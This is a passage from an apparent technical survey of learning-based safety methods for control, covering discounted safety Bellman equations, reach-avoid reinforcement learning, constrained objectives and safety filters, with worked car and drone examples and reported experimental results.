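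The difference is clearest on the ten-variable narrow-road problem, where one car has to give way early in an eight-second horizon. From typical starting states, the two cars succeeded in 99.7% of runs, compared with 2.5% for the planner-based solver and 3.5% for a reinforcement learning solver. Feng and Bansal also developed the planner-based solver, so its low success rate is unlikely to be due to poor tuning.

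With the new solver, a quadrotor flying through a gate succeeded from 4.8% of random states, compared with 0.6% for the planner-based solver and 2.1% for a carefully tuned planner. Failure was already unavoidable from most of the states. On the publisher-subscriber system, which had the most variables (80), the mean squared errors were 0.023 for the new solver and 0.026 for the planner-based one. This difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the system gave the weakest evidence of a difference between the two methods.

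A shorter time step doesn't always help. On the narrow road, success was 99.99% with steps of 0.125 seconds but 82% with steps of 0.025 seconds. With the shorter steps, errors can pass backward through 320 steps instead of 64. They also make the two ends of an input's range lead to nearly equal values, which small network errors can put in the wrong order. Trying only the ends of each range also introduces error, because with finite steps the best input may lie in between. In problems without a disturbance, this makes the safe set too small. If there is an opponent who is also limited to the ends of each range, the safe set can be too small or too large.

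Feng and colleagues also trained a value function for racing. It takes a 128-by-128-pixel overhead image of the track and a few measurements such as speed and steering angle, for a total of more than 16,000 inputs, although the car's motion involves only a few variables. On three tracks absent from training, a filtered controller completed 50 simulated 40-second runs without a collision, at an average of 9.2 m/s. Without the filter, 48% of the runs ended in a crash. Fifty runs without a collision are compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 6%.

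With the filter, a small physical car then drove ten laps of a new track without a collision, while the unfiltered controller crashed three times in its first lap. The car's top speed was 1.5 m/s. The overhead images came from a laptop rather than a camera. The laptop drew them using a map made on a slow first lap and the car's position from a motion-capture system.

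## The discounted safety Bellman equation

Most of the neural solvers described so far need the machine's equations of motion, whereas reinforcement learning needs only recorded transitions (a state, the action taken, the safety margin and the next state). Its algorithms repeatedly apply a Bellman update, which must converge to the right answer from any initial guess. The Bellman equation for the worst safety margin over time has this property only with a discount factor, and the usual ways of adding one make some unsafe states look safe.

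### Why the undiscounted update can go wrong

Without a disturbance, the update is

$$V(x) \leftarrow \min\left\{ \ell(x),\ \max_u V(x_{\text{next}}) \right\}.$$

Like the stationary Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, this Bellman equation has false solutions. Any constant below the lowest margin is a false solution, because the update leaves it unchanged.

Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) use these constants in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* to show that the update is not a contraction. A contraction brings any two guesses closer together by at least a fixed factor, but this update leaves two constants that both solve the equation unchanged, so the distance between them does not shrink.

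A grid solver avoids the false solutions by starting from $V = \ell$. A learner can start there too, but its network then makes errors, and the update corrects only some of them. For a car parked 10 metres from the wall with its engine off, the next state is the same as the present one, so the update is $V \leftarrow \min\{10, V\}$. If an error raises the value to 15, the next update restores it to 10. If an error lowers it to 3, it stays at 3, and an error that lowers it to -1 makes the parked car count as unsafe from then on. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate using the estimate at the next state, may not find the safety value.

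### Two ways to discount a minimum

Multiplying later rewards by powers of $\gamma$ reduces their effect on a sum, but multiplying later margins by the same powers can increase their effect on a minimum. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a margin of 5 metres sixteen steps ahead would count as 0.93 metres, and would become the smallest margin in a run whose actual margin never drops below 1 metre.

Akametalu and colleagues solve this by shifting the margins before discounting them. They limit the margin to a largest value $L$ and subtract $L$ from it, so that every number is zero or negative and shrinks towards zero as it recedes into the future. They then take the minimum and add $L$ back:

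$$Z(x_0) = L + \max_{u(\cdot)} \min_{t} \gamma^t \left( \ell(x_t) - L \right).$$

This minimum discounted reward satisfies

$$Z(x) = \min\left\{ \ell(x),\ (1-\gamma)L + \gamma \max_u Z(x_{\text{next}}) \right\}.$$

In 2019, Fisac and colleagues put the discount into the Bellman equation directly:

$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(x) + \gamma \min\left\{ \ell(x),\ \max_u V(x_{\text{next}}) \right\}.$$

This is the same as

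$$V(x) = \min\left\{ \ell(x),\ (1-\gamma)\,\ell(x) + \gamma \max_u V(x_{\text{next}}) \right\}.$$

Both repairs mix the future value with a number that doesn't depend on the current value estimate. Akametalu and colleagues use the largest margin, and Fisac and colleagues use the present margin. With a disturbance, $\max_u \min_d$ replaces $\max_u$. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still builds on the max-min form of the 2019 equation.

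One can read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that a run stops at each step. Imagine an opponent who may end the run at any moment and whose aim is a low margin at the end. Each time the opponent decides to wait, there is a chance of $1-\gamma$ that the run ends there anyway, with the margin it has at that moment. The discounted value is the expected final margin:

$$V(x_0) = \max_{u(\cdot)} \min_t \left[ (1-\gamma)\sum_{k<t} \gamma^k \ell(x_k) + \gamma^t \ell(x_t) \right].$$

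Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, object that the 2019 discount is an ad hoc change to the update rather than derived from a score for whole trajectories. The formula above is such a score for systems without disturbance, and Kim and Kim (2026), in *Deep QP Safety Filter*, give its continuous-time version. The discount therefore has a meaning, but the discounted score measures something slightly different from whether the car will ever crash.

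### Why the discounted update converges

Take two guesses, $V$ and $W$, that differ by at most $e$ at any state. Apply the 2019 update to both.

1. At every next state, $V$ is at most $W + e$. The best value the controller can reach according to $V$ is therefore at most $e$ above the best according to $W$, and the reverse is also true. Adding a minimum over disturbances doesn't change this.
2. Taking the smaller of each result and the same margin $\ell(x)$ can't widen the gap.
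3. Multiplying by $\gamma$ reduces the gap to at most $\gamma e$. Adding $(1-\gamma)\ell(x)$ to both leaves it unchanged.

The update is therefore a contraction. If $V$ and $W$ both solved the equation, the update would leave both unchanged, so $e$ would be at most $\gamma e$. That is possible only if $e$ is zero, so the equation has only one solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any initial guess. The same proof works for the minimum discounted reward.

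With discounting, repeated updates correct the parked car's value. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a mistaken value of 3 becomes $0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 3 = 3.7$ after one update and 4.33 after two, and it continues to rise towards 10.

Akametalu and colleagues checked this on a point that can accelerate at up to 2 units in either direction and must stay inside a box of positions and speeds. On a grid of 161 by 161 nodes, a computation started from zero everywhere ended within 0.0003 of one started from the shifted margin. A solver can therefore start from old values after any change in the model, whereas an undiscounted solver started this way may get stuck if those values are too low. The contraction also permits policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating one controller and improving it. In their test, policy iteration took longer overall, at 326 seconds with 500 possible actions, compared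 with 65 seconds for the ordinary updates.

They also wrote down a temporal-difference version but left testing it to later work. Fisac and colleagues did the tests in 2019 with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates a value $Q(x,u)$ for each action in each state:

$$Q(x,u) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,\ell(x) + \gamma \min\left\{ \ell(x),\ \max_{u'} Q(x_{\text{next}},u') \right\}.$$

A recorded transition supplies everything on the right-hand side of the equation except the network's estimate, so the learner needs no equations of motion. After training, the safest action is the one with the highest $Q$. They compared the learned values with exact and grid solutions on small problems. They then trained safety values and controllers for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, partly with policy gradient methods, which adjust a network that chooses the actions. For the largest systems,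 they couldn't compute grid solutions for comparison.

### How discounting makes doomed states look safe

Suppose a machine has no choice of action, and its margins are 4, 3, 2 and 1, followed by -1 forever. It will fail from every state, so the true value of each is -1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the 2019 equation gives $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-1) = -0.80$ for the state with margin 1, then $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times (-0.80) = -0.52$ for the state with margin 2, and so on backward.

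| Present margin | True value | Minimum discounted reward, γ = 0.9, L = 4 | 2019 equation, γ = 0.9 | 2019 equation, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | -1 | 0.72 | 0.25 | -0.86 |
| 3 | -1 | 0.36 | -0.17 | -0.91 |
| 2 | -1 | -0.05 | -0.52 | -0.95 |
| 1 | -1 | -0.50 | -0.80 | -0.98 |
| -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 |

At $\gamma = 0.9$, the 2019 equation labels the first state safe although failure is four steps away. In the stopping game, the run has a 34% chance of ending before the failure, and the positive margins in those runs outweigh the failures in the rest. The minimum discounted reward gets the first two states wrong because it mixes in the largest margin, $L$, and its error depends on the designer's choice of $L$. With $L = 40$, the value of the first state would be 4, no lower than its margin.

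The error is always in this direction. The true value never exceeds the present margin or $L$, so mixing in either of them can only raise it. For a safety filter, that is the dangerous direction. (In the reach-avoid version, by contrast, the discounted set always lies inside the true one, according to *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021).)

The car shows how large the error can be. In continuous time, a discount rate of $\rho$ per second corresponds to $\gamma = e^{-\rho h}$ for steps of $h$ seconds. For a car moving towards the wall under full braking and the worst disturbance, Kim and Kim's formula works out at

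$$V = p - \int_0^{v/3} e^{-\rho t}(v - 3t)\,dt = p - \frac{v}{\rho} + \frac{3}{\rho^2}\left(1 - e^{-\rho v/3}\right).$$

The integral is the stopping distance, with each metre weighted less the later the car covers it. The table gives the results at 12 m/s with ten steps per second. The last column is the number of updates that guarantees a thousandfold reduction in the initial error.

| Discount rate (per second) | γ | Distance from which the car counts as safe (m) | Value at 20 m | Updates |
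|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.905 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 70 |
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 21.1 | -1.1 | 690 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 23.7 | -3.7 | 6,900 |
| 0 | 1 | 24 | -4 | no guarantee |

With a discount factor of about 0.9, which would be ordinary in a reward problem, a car that needs 24 metres to stop counts as safe at 10 metres. The effect of the factor also depends on the length of the time step. At a hundred steps per second, $\gamma = 0.99$ corresponds to a discount rate of 1 per second, and the distance at which the car counts as safe falls back to about 9 metres.

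Akametalu and colleagues give a correction that works when the longest time to failure is known. If the worst moment always comes within $n$ steps, every unsafe state has a discounted value of at most $L(1-\gamma^n)$, so the correction treats all states with values up to that limit as unsafe. In the example with margins 4, 3, 2, 1 and -1, the limit is 1.38, which catches all five states. But the correction can be very cautious. With margins limited to 40 metres, a discount rate of 0.1 per second and a worst moment within four seconds, it treats every state with a value up to 13 metres as unsafe.

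### Raising the discount factor during training

The usual remedy is to begin training with a low discount factor and raise it towards 1. Early updates converge quickly to a rough, optimistic estimate, and later ones move it towards the true value. In an experiment described below, the factor rose from 0.9 to 0.99.

Solving the equation gets harder as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because it takes more updates, as the table shows, and small errors matter more. Akametalu and colleagues cite a standard result that if one more update would change a guess by at most $\delta$ at any state, the guess is within $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the solution. If that change is at most one centimetre, the guess is guaranteed to be within 10 centimetres of the solution at $\gamma = 0.9$, but only within 10 metres at $\gamma = 0.999$. These are worst-case bounds, and a well-trained network may do much better. Still,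 the designer has to choose between a lower $\gamma$, which makes the problem easy to solve but too optimistic, and a $\gamma$ near 1, which makes it nearly correct but barely stable. Several papers published in 2026 try to avoid this choice.

### Keeping the sign exact

Solanki and colleagues return to a sum of costs over time. The running cost is zero outside the failure set and negative inside it, and the value is the discounted total under the best control. Discounting multiplies each cost by a positive number, so it can't turn a negative total into zero. Whatever the discount, the value is negative exactly when the controller can't avoid entering the failure set, and zero otherwise.

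Their paper proves that this value is the only bounded viscosity solution of a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, that the one-step Bellman update is a contraction, and that practical versions of the update converge to the solution as the time step shrinks. This formally links the two theories, since the backward reachable tube is now the set of states where an ordinary reinforcement learning objective is negative. They tested this on a classical benchmark by comparing learned values with a grid solution. The proofs cover systems without a disturbance.

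The price is the one that any penalty for actual collisions has: the value doesn't show how narrowly a safe car avoids the wall. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, return to the minimum instead. They multiply each margin by a discount without shifting it first, which for avoidance gives

$$V(x) = \min\left\{ \ell(x),\ \gamma \max_u V(x_{\text{next}}) \right\}.$$

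The full version also checks the margin between steps. The formulation starts from the control barrier-value function of Choi and colleagues, but uses a factor that shrinks with time instead of growing, which makes the update a contraction. The main theorems state that the equation has exactly one solution and that the corresponding Hamilton-Jacobi inequality has the same one.

For the machine with margins 4, 3, 2, 1 and -1, the values at $\gamma = 0.9$ are -0.66, -0.73, -0.81, -0.90 and -1, and all have the right sign. The car at 20 metres and 12 m/s has a value of -0.13 at a discount rate of 1 per second, whereas the 2019 equation gives 10.9.

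The sign is exact, but it may be hard to learn. Shrinking a positive margin makes it a candidate for the minimum, which is the problem that the 2018 shift avoided. Over an infinite horizon, the factor shrinks every positive margin towards zero, so every safe state has a value of zero. Unsafe states can have values very close to zero. At 23.9 metres and 12 m/s, the car will overrun the wall by 10 centimetres, but its discounted value is about -0.002 metres. A network with an error of a centimetre can't distinguish this state from a safe one. A filter also can't use a positive threshold, because no state would pass. Inside the safe set, the value is flat, so its slope can't be used to choose a control.

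El-Hajj and colleagues tested the equation on two small systems. In the first, a point with position and speed had to reach a target. It can do so from anywhere over an infinite horizon, so there was no boundary to compare. In the second, a car with constant speed and a limited turn rate had to avoid a disc. The boundary from the learned values matched the one from a grid solver well, though they show this in a plot and give no error figure. In both tests, the training targets came from exact simulations of a known model. They acknowledge that this is closer to approximate dynamic programming than to reinforcement learning with unknown dynamics.

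They also point out that the contraction proof covers only exact updates, a gap that affects all the methods in this section. A learner instead fits a network to the updated values, and the combination of update and fit is not guaranteed to be a contraction. Whether it converges for their equation remains an open question.

### Looking further ahead

The 2019 update looks one step ahead and relies on the network's estimate for everything after that. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, use a random number of steps $n$ from a recorded run. With margins positive when safe, their training target is

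$$\min\left\{ \ell(x_t),\ \ell(x_{t+1}),\ \dots,\ \ell(x_{t+n-1}),\ V(x_{t+n}) \right\},$$

where the last term is included only with probability $\delta^n$. The average of $n$ is $1/(1-\lambda)$, so $\lambda = 0.99$ means looking 100 steps ahead on average.

The update is a contraction whenever $\delta$ is below 1, because the network's estimate then enters only some of the targets. Accuracy depends on $\lambda$, and the solution approaches the true value as $\lambda$ approaches 1. When both are 0.99, the estimate enters slightly less than half of the targets, so each update at least halves the largest error, whereas a discount factor of 0.99 guarantees a reduction of only 1%. In the example with margins 4, 3, 2, 1 and -1, the first state gets about -0.997, compared with -0.86 from the 2019 equation at $\gamma = 0.99$.

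The method needs long stretches of recorded data. It also evaluates a given controller instead of searching for the best one, so a negative value means that this controller will fail, though another might not.

The experiments used the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. The tasks were balancing on flat ground, balancing on slopes and stairs, and avoiding moving obstacles. In training, a random event at the start of each run pushed the robot towards danger. The main baseline was the 2019 equation with a discount factor rising from 0.9 to 0.99. Chen and colleagues report significantly better estimates of both the safe set's boundary and the margins, and also ran the method on a physical robot. For their reference labels, they assumed that a robot safe at the end of a run stays safe afterwards, which they admit may not hold.

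### A contraction without a discount

Each discounted equation so far mixes the future value with a known quantity: the largest margin, the present margin or, in the sign-preserving version, zero. All of these distort the value. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead mixes in the value at a slightly later time.

Like the window-based solver of Feng and colleagues, their method works backward from the end of a finite horizon, with a separate network for each time. Suppose the network for time $t+h$ is finished. The next network has to satisfy

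$$V(x,t) = \min\left\{ \ell(x),\ (1-\beta)\,V(x,t+h) + \beta \max_u V\big(x + k f(x,u),\,t\big) \right\}, \qquad \beta = \frac{h}{h+k}.$$

$h$ is the time between networks, and $k$ is the length of the short simulated step used to estimate the Hamiltonian. The equation comes from the avoidance equation by replacing the time derivative with a difference over $h$ and the Hamiltonian with a difference over $k$. The finished network is a fixed term, as the present margin was in the 2019 equation, so the update is a contraction with factor $\beta$. When $h = k$, each update halves the largest error.

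Lee and colleagues prove that the solution converges to the true, undiscounted value as both steps shrink to zero. A standard bound on the effect of approximation errors in such methods contains the factor $1/(1-\beta)^2$, which is 4 for $\beta = 0.5$ and 10,000 for $\beta = 0.99$. But the bound applies to only one network at a time, and errors in a finished network pass into all the earlier ones. The number of networks also grows with the horizon, and the formulation does not include a disturbance.

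During training, the method searches for states near the boundary by repeatedly halving the gap between a state the network classifies as safe and one it classifies as unsafe. It also simulates the learned controller from each training state and uses the simulated result whenever it is lower than the network's estimate, which reduces the risk of classifying an unsafe state as safe. The loss contains only values, unlike DeepReach's loss, which contains the value function's gradient. The method uses the gradient only to choose controls.

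Lee and colleagues tested their method on a vertical drone, a quadrotor with 13 state variables and the publisher-subscriber system with 40. They report results competitive with solvers trained on the equation. On the drone and the publisher-subscriber system, the boundary was more accurate and depended less on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They add that measures based on volume can miss errors in the boundary.

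### Learning the derivatives as well

A learned value is enough for a filter that switches between two controllers. A smoother filter solves a quadratic program, which also requires the rate at which the value changes under each possible control, $\nabla V \cdot f(x,u)$. Computing this rate normally takes a model, but Kim and Kim use the same recorded transitions to train a second network to predict it.

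Their method assumes that the control enters the dynamics linearly, so the value's rate of change is also linear in the control. For the car at 10 m/s without disturbance, the undiscounted value is $p - v^2/8$ and changes at the rate $-10 - 2.5u$. Once the second network has learned the two coefficients, $-10$ and $-2.5$, the filter can find the closest acceptable control without a model of the car's brakes or mass.

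Kim and Kim derive one update for the value and another for its rate of change. They prove that each update is a contraction when the other quantity is fixed. Both networks change during training, so the two theorems alone don't cover it. The value is also discounted, as in the 2019 family, so it overestimates safety unless the discount rate is close to zero.

In simulation, the learned values converged to the exact solution where one was available. When the method was used as a filter while another network learned a task, it substantially reduced failures before training had converged, and the task network reached higher rewards sooner than with competing methods. The method also worked on a system whose state can jump abruptly, which the theory's assumptions exclude. But the filter starts with no information about the machine, so it can't prevent every failure while it is still learning.

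## Learning to reach goals and earn reward within safety limits

A learner that maximises only its safety margin has no incentive to move, because staying still is usually safest. Researchers have therefore added either a target to reach or a reward to earn while staying safe.

### The discounted reach-avoid equation

Kai-Chieh Hsu, Vicenç Rubies-Royo, Claire Tomlin and Jaime Fisac took the first approach in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*. Without a discount, the reach-avoid value satisfies

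$$V(x) = \min\left\{ \ell(x),\ \max\left\{ g(x),\ \max_u V(x_{\text{next}}) \right\} \right\},$$

where $g$ is positive inside the target. This is the double-obstacle equation in discrete time, without a disturbance. At each step the controller either counts the present moment as the arrival or carries on.

This update isn't a contraction, so they added a discount:

$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\min\{\ell(x), g(x)\} + \gamma \min\left\{ \ell(x),\ \max\left\{ g(x),\ \max_u V(x_{\text{next}}) \right\} \right\}.$$

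As in the safety equation, $1-\gamma$ is the chance that the run stops at this step. If it does, its score is $\min\{\ell, g\}$, which is positive only if the system is already in the target and safe.

Discounting makes doomed states look safe in the safety equation, but here it can make successful states look like failures. The true value is never below $\min\{\ell, g\}$, so mixing in that minimum can only lower the result. Suppose a machine with plenty of clearance and no choice of action moves towards its target, with $g$ equal to -4, -3, -2, -1 and then 1 forever. The true value of every state is 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the equation gives 0.80 one step before the target, 0.52 two steps before, 0.17 three steps before and -0.25 at the first state. The negative value marks the first state as a failure, although the machine reaches the target four steps later. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the first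 state gets 0.86.

Hsu and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the discounted set approaches the true one from inside as $\gamma$ approaches 1. This holds for the exact solution, but a network's errors can still make the estimated set too large or too small. They also prove that Q-learning with this update converges under conditions like those for ordinary Q-learning when the values are stored in a table with an entry for each state and action. The proof does not cover deep networks.

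Learning to reach a target and learning to avoid obstacles separately would not give the set of states from which a robot can reach the target safely. From some states, the robot can either reach the target by driving through an obstacle or avoid the obstacle by stopping short, but not both.

The 2021 experiments were small by current standards. In one experiment, a point that always moved upward and could only steer sideways had to reach a box without hitting three others. The learned sets grew towards the exact set as $\gamma$ increased. In another, a deep Q-network learned to steer the spacecraft in the Lunar Lander benchmark to a target region without touching the terrain or the screen edges. According to the survey by Ganai and colleagues, the largest system had six state variables. Because the networks had no guarantee of their own, Hsu and colleagues treated the learned policy as an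 "untrusted oracle" and used a supervisor to check it by planning ahead with a model.

### How an average limit permits avoidable crashes

Many tasks have no single target, and a reward describes them better. The usual way to combine reward with safety is a constrained Markov decision process, in which the learner maximises expected reward while keeping the expected total cost of violations below a limit. Most algorithms use a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that rises while the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

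Suppose the car always starts at 12 m/s on a calm, level road, so it needs 18 metres to stop. It can brake at once and earn 8 points, or coast for a second before braking and earn 10. A crash has a cost of 1, and the average cost must not exceed 0.05. The table gives the smallest margin for each choice.

| Starting distance (m) | Episodes in 100 | Braking at once (m) | Coasting first (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
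| 40 | 95 | 22 | 10 |
| 20 | 3 | 2 | -10 |
| 15 | 2 | -3 | -15 |

Coasting everywhere earns 10 points on average and crashes in five of 100 episodes, which meets the average limit. It is therefore the best policy under that limit, although three of the crashes were avoidable. The other two were unavoidable, but coasting raises their impact speed from 4.9 to 11 m/s.

A limit of 0.02 would rule out the avoidable crashes, but the designer would need to know how often a crash is unavoidable to choose it. No policy can meet a limit below 0.02.

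### A constraint at every state

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the average limit with a condition on each starting state. Let $S$ be the maximal safe set, $V_r^\pi(x)$ the expected reward of policy $\pi$ from state $x$, and $V^\pi(x)$ the smallest margin that will ever occur under that policy. The learner solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[ \begin{cases} V_r^\pi(x) & \text{if } x \in S, \\ V^\pi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \right] \quad \text{with } V^\pi(x) \ge 0 \text{ for every starting state in } S.$$

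In the example, the best policy coasts from 40 metres and brakes immediately from 20 and 15 metres. It earns 9.9 points on average, so preventing the avoidable crashes and making the others less severe lowers the average by 0.1 points.

The constraint uses the policy's own safety value, which satisfies $V^\pi(x) = \min\{\ell(x), V^\pi(x_{\text{next}})\}$. A learner that followed the controls that achieve the best possible safety value would take the safest action in every state, braking at once even from 40 metres.

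Because the set $S$ is unknown at the start of training, Yu and colleagues learn a separate multiplier $\lambda(x)$ for each state and maximise the average of $V_r^\pi(x) + \lambda(x)V^\pi(x)$. Where the policy is safe, the multiplier can fall to zero, leaving only the reward. In states where no policy can stay safe, $V^\pi$ remains negative, so the multiplier grows until the margin outweighs the reward. They cap the multiplier to keep it finite, and argue that the solution matches that of the original problem as the cap goes to infinity.

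They prove convergence to a local optimum for deterministic dynamics. In the proof, parts of the learner change at such different speeds that the faster parts have effectively settled before the slower ones change much. Such proofs need step sizes that shrink towards zero at different rates, which practical deep learning rarely uses. In tests on two robotics benchmarks, the method satisfied its constraints and earned competitive rewards. Ganai and colleagues report that the largest test had 112 inputs, but these were based on lidar readings, so they don't correspond to 112 variables of motion.

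### When the dynamics are random

When the dynamics are random, a policy's smallest margin can differ from run to run. Averaging these margins hides crashes. If nine runs clear the wall by 5 metres and the tenth overruns it by 10, the average margin is still positive, at 3.5 metres, despite the crash.

Putting an average into the safety equation can be even worse. Suppose a drone has 2 metres of clearance, and the next gust will change that to either 12 metres or -4, with equal probability. Nothing changes after that. The drone's smallest clearance will be either 2 or -4, which averages to -1. But the equation first averages the next values to get 4, then takes the smaller of 2 and 4, so it gives the state a value of 2 even though the drone crashes in half the runs.

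RESPO, the method in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), judges whether a state is feasible by its probability of failure, which can be averaged over next states without this error. The probability is 1 in the failure set, and everywhere else it equals the expected probability at the next state. For the drone, it is 0.5.

RESPO also replaces the smallest margin with the expected discounted total of violation costs. These costs are never negative, so their expected total is zero exactly when the policy stays safe with probability one. In feasible states, RESPO requires this total to be zero, so the three avoidable crashes in the car example would break its constraint. In other states, it minimises the total, which reflects the size and frequency of violations. Under some assumptions, this brings the system back into the feasible set whenever a suitable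 control exists.

However, a requirement of zero is strict. If a rare gust can overturn the drone no matter what the drone does, no state is strictly feasible, and the designer still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### A cost budget as an extra state

Multiplier methods adjust the policy and the penalty against each other, which can make training unstable. So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by giving the learner a budget $z$ for the cost of the task. The budget becomes an extra state that falls as the system incurs costs. If no cost $c$ is negative, the remaining budget works like a second safety margin:

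$$V(x,z) = \min\left\{ \ell(x),\ z,\ \max_u V\big(x_{\text{next}},\ z - c(x,u)\big) \right\}.$$

The value for a given budget is at least zero when some policy can stay safe within that budget. In the inner problem, the learner finds the best policy for each budget. The outer problem is to find the smallest budget for which the value is at least zero.

In the car example, the cost can be the 2 points lost by braking at once. From 40 metres, a budget of zero is enough, so the car coasts. From 20 metres with a budget of 1, braking exceeds the budget by 1 and coasting takes the car 10 metres past the wall, so the value is -1. The smallest budget that works from there is 2, and the car then brakes. From 15 metres no budget is enough, because every policy crashes.

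So and Fan combine on-policy reinforcement learning with neural network regression, and report more stable training. Their tasks require a system to settle in a desired region while avoiding failure. The largest test used a model of an F-16 fighter jet with 17 state variables, far too many to solve on a grid. Ganai and colleagues list the method among those for deterministic dynamics.

### A safety value inside an average limit

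*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned safety value with an average limit. The task is to steer around an obstacle on a slippery road without skidding, so the margin accounts for both the distance to the obstacle and the car's stability.

Five professional drivers made more than 300 avoidance runs, which yielded about 4.4 million training samples after augmentation. A network learned the safety value over six state variables from these samples, using a discounted update with $\gamma = 0.99$. The underlying equation includes a worst-case disturbance, but the training target uses only the recorded next state, so training includes no disturbance worse than those in the data.

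The safety value then defines a cost for a second learner, which is zero inside the learned safe set and rises to 1 outside it. The expected discounted total cost is limited to 1. A policy could meet that limit while taking ten fully unsafe steps in one out of ten episodes, so the weakness shown in the car example remains.

In simulation, all three versions of the method avoided the obstacle in every run. The full version also returned to its lane and reached the goal in every run. The version whose cost used only the current margin did so in 70% of runs, and the version with a simpler multiplier update did so in 90%. These figures come from ten random seeds, which are too few to show that the multiplier update matters.

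Jiang and colleagues then drove a production car at about 15 m/s with its stability control off, and compared the policy with a planner followed by model predictive control. The policy reduced the peak sideways speed from 1.24 to 0.67 m/s and the peak steering angle from 11.3 to 5.0 degrees. The policy's transfer to a real car is encouraging, but they present only one comparison, which can't establish a failure rate.

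### One value for reward and safety

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* puts both objectives into one equation:

$$Q(x,u,d) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r,\ell\} + \gamma \min\left\{ r + \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{u'}\min_{d'} Q(x_{\text{next}},u',d')\Big],\ Q_{\text{safe}}(x,u,d) \right\}.$$

The first term in the second minimum is the usual reward to come. $Q_{\text{safe}}$ is the discounted safety value of the current policy, which the learner estimates at the same time, and it caps the reward. If an action leads to failure, its safety value should be negative, and the joint value cannot exceed that safety value, however large the later reward.

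For safe actions, the ceiling should be too high to matter. The designer therefore multiplies the margin by a large constant $K$, and the equation then reduces to the ordinary one for rewards. The convergence theorem requires

$$K \ge \frac{(2-\gamma)R}{(1-\gamma)\delta},$$

where $R$ is the largest reward per step and $\delta$ is the smallest safety value, before scaling, that any safe policy has in the safe set. With $R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the constant must be at least 1,010. Such large numbers can make training unstable, so in practice the designer tunes $K$ by hand.

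The theorem states that the learner converges to the highest reward any safe policy can earn. It covers tables with finitely many states, actions and disturbances, and the safety value must learn much faster than the joint value. Two other conditions are hard to check:

- Learning must end up close to a table whose best actions are all safe. The theorem doesn't show that it gets there from any starting point.
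- The safety value must be negative for every action that might leave the safe set. Too low a discount factor can break this condition. So can random dynamics, because the safety equation averages over next states before taking the minimum, as in the drone example.

The experiments used neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. They compared the method, JointSAC, with a least-restrictive safety filter and three learners that limit average cost. The comparison used 11 simulated tasks with an adversarial disturbance. Each result averages 1,500 runs, 300 for each of five trained policies. The table gives reward and cost for four of the tasks.

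| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | PPO-Lag | SAC-Lag | PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 / 0.03 | 1,170 / 0 | 1,074 / 0.97 | 755 / 0.40 | 1,374 / 0 |
| Walker | 2,870 / 0 | 973 / 0 | 3,963 / 0.25 | 701 / 0.27 | 850 / 0.01 |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 1,783 / 0 | 986 / 0.01 | 2,214 / 152.87 | 2,256 / 0.15 | 453 / 0.01 |
| Walker, speed limit | 1,842 / 0.01 | 547 / 0.35 | 1,583 / 1.56 | 462 / 0.76 | 640 / 0.22 |

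JointSAC earned the highest reward on six of the 11 tasks and beat the filter's reward on ten. Its average cost never exceeded 0.03 but was not always zero, so the networks did not achieve the strict safety that the theorem guarantees.

### A guarantee that does not depend on convergence

None of these convergence proofs covers the deep networks that the experiments used. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) presents a guarantee that holds even if training goes badly.

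They start from a small base set in which a simple, verified controller keeps the system safe forever. For the car, the base set could be the states in which it is stopped in front of the wall. A backup policy has to bring the system into the base set within a fixed time without failing, and the states from which it succeeds form the backup set. If the backup policy is full braking on a calm road, the backup set is limited to speeds of up to 8 m/s with a time limit of two seconds, or 12 m/s with three seconds.

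A network learns the backup policy by solving a simplified reach-avoid problem. The policy scores $\beta^N$ if it reaches the base set safely in $N$ steps and zero if it fails. Because $\beta$ is a discount factor, faster arrivals score higher.

At each decision, the controller simulates the backup policy from the current state and computes how changing the action would affect that run. The last layer of the task network then replaces the proposed action with the nearest one that keeps a safe backup available. The task policy trains through this layer, so it can learn to account for the corrections.

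Yun and colleagues prove the following:

- From any starting state in the backup set, the system stays safe at every sampling time and the inputs stay within their limits, whatever the task network proposes.
- The best policy that satisfies the layer's constraints earns as much as any policy the backup can certify. It is the best safe policy overall only if the certified policies include one.
- A network with this layer can approximate the policies that satisfy the constraints as closely as desired, provided the network could do so for policies without constraints.

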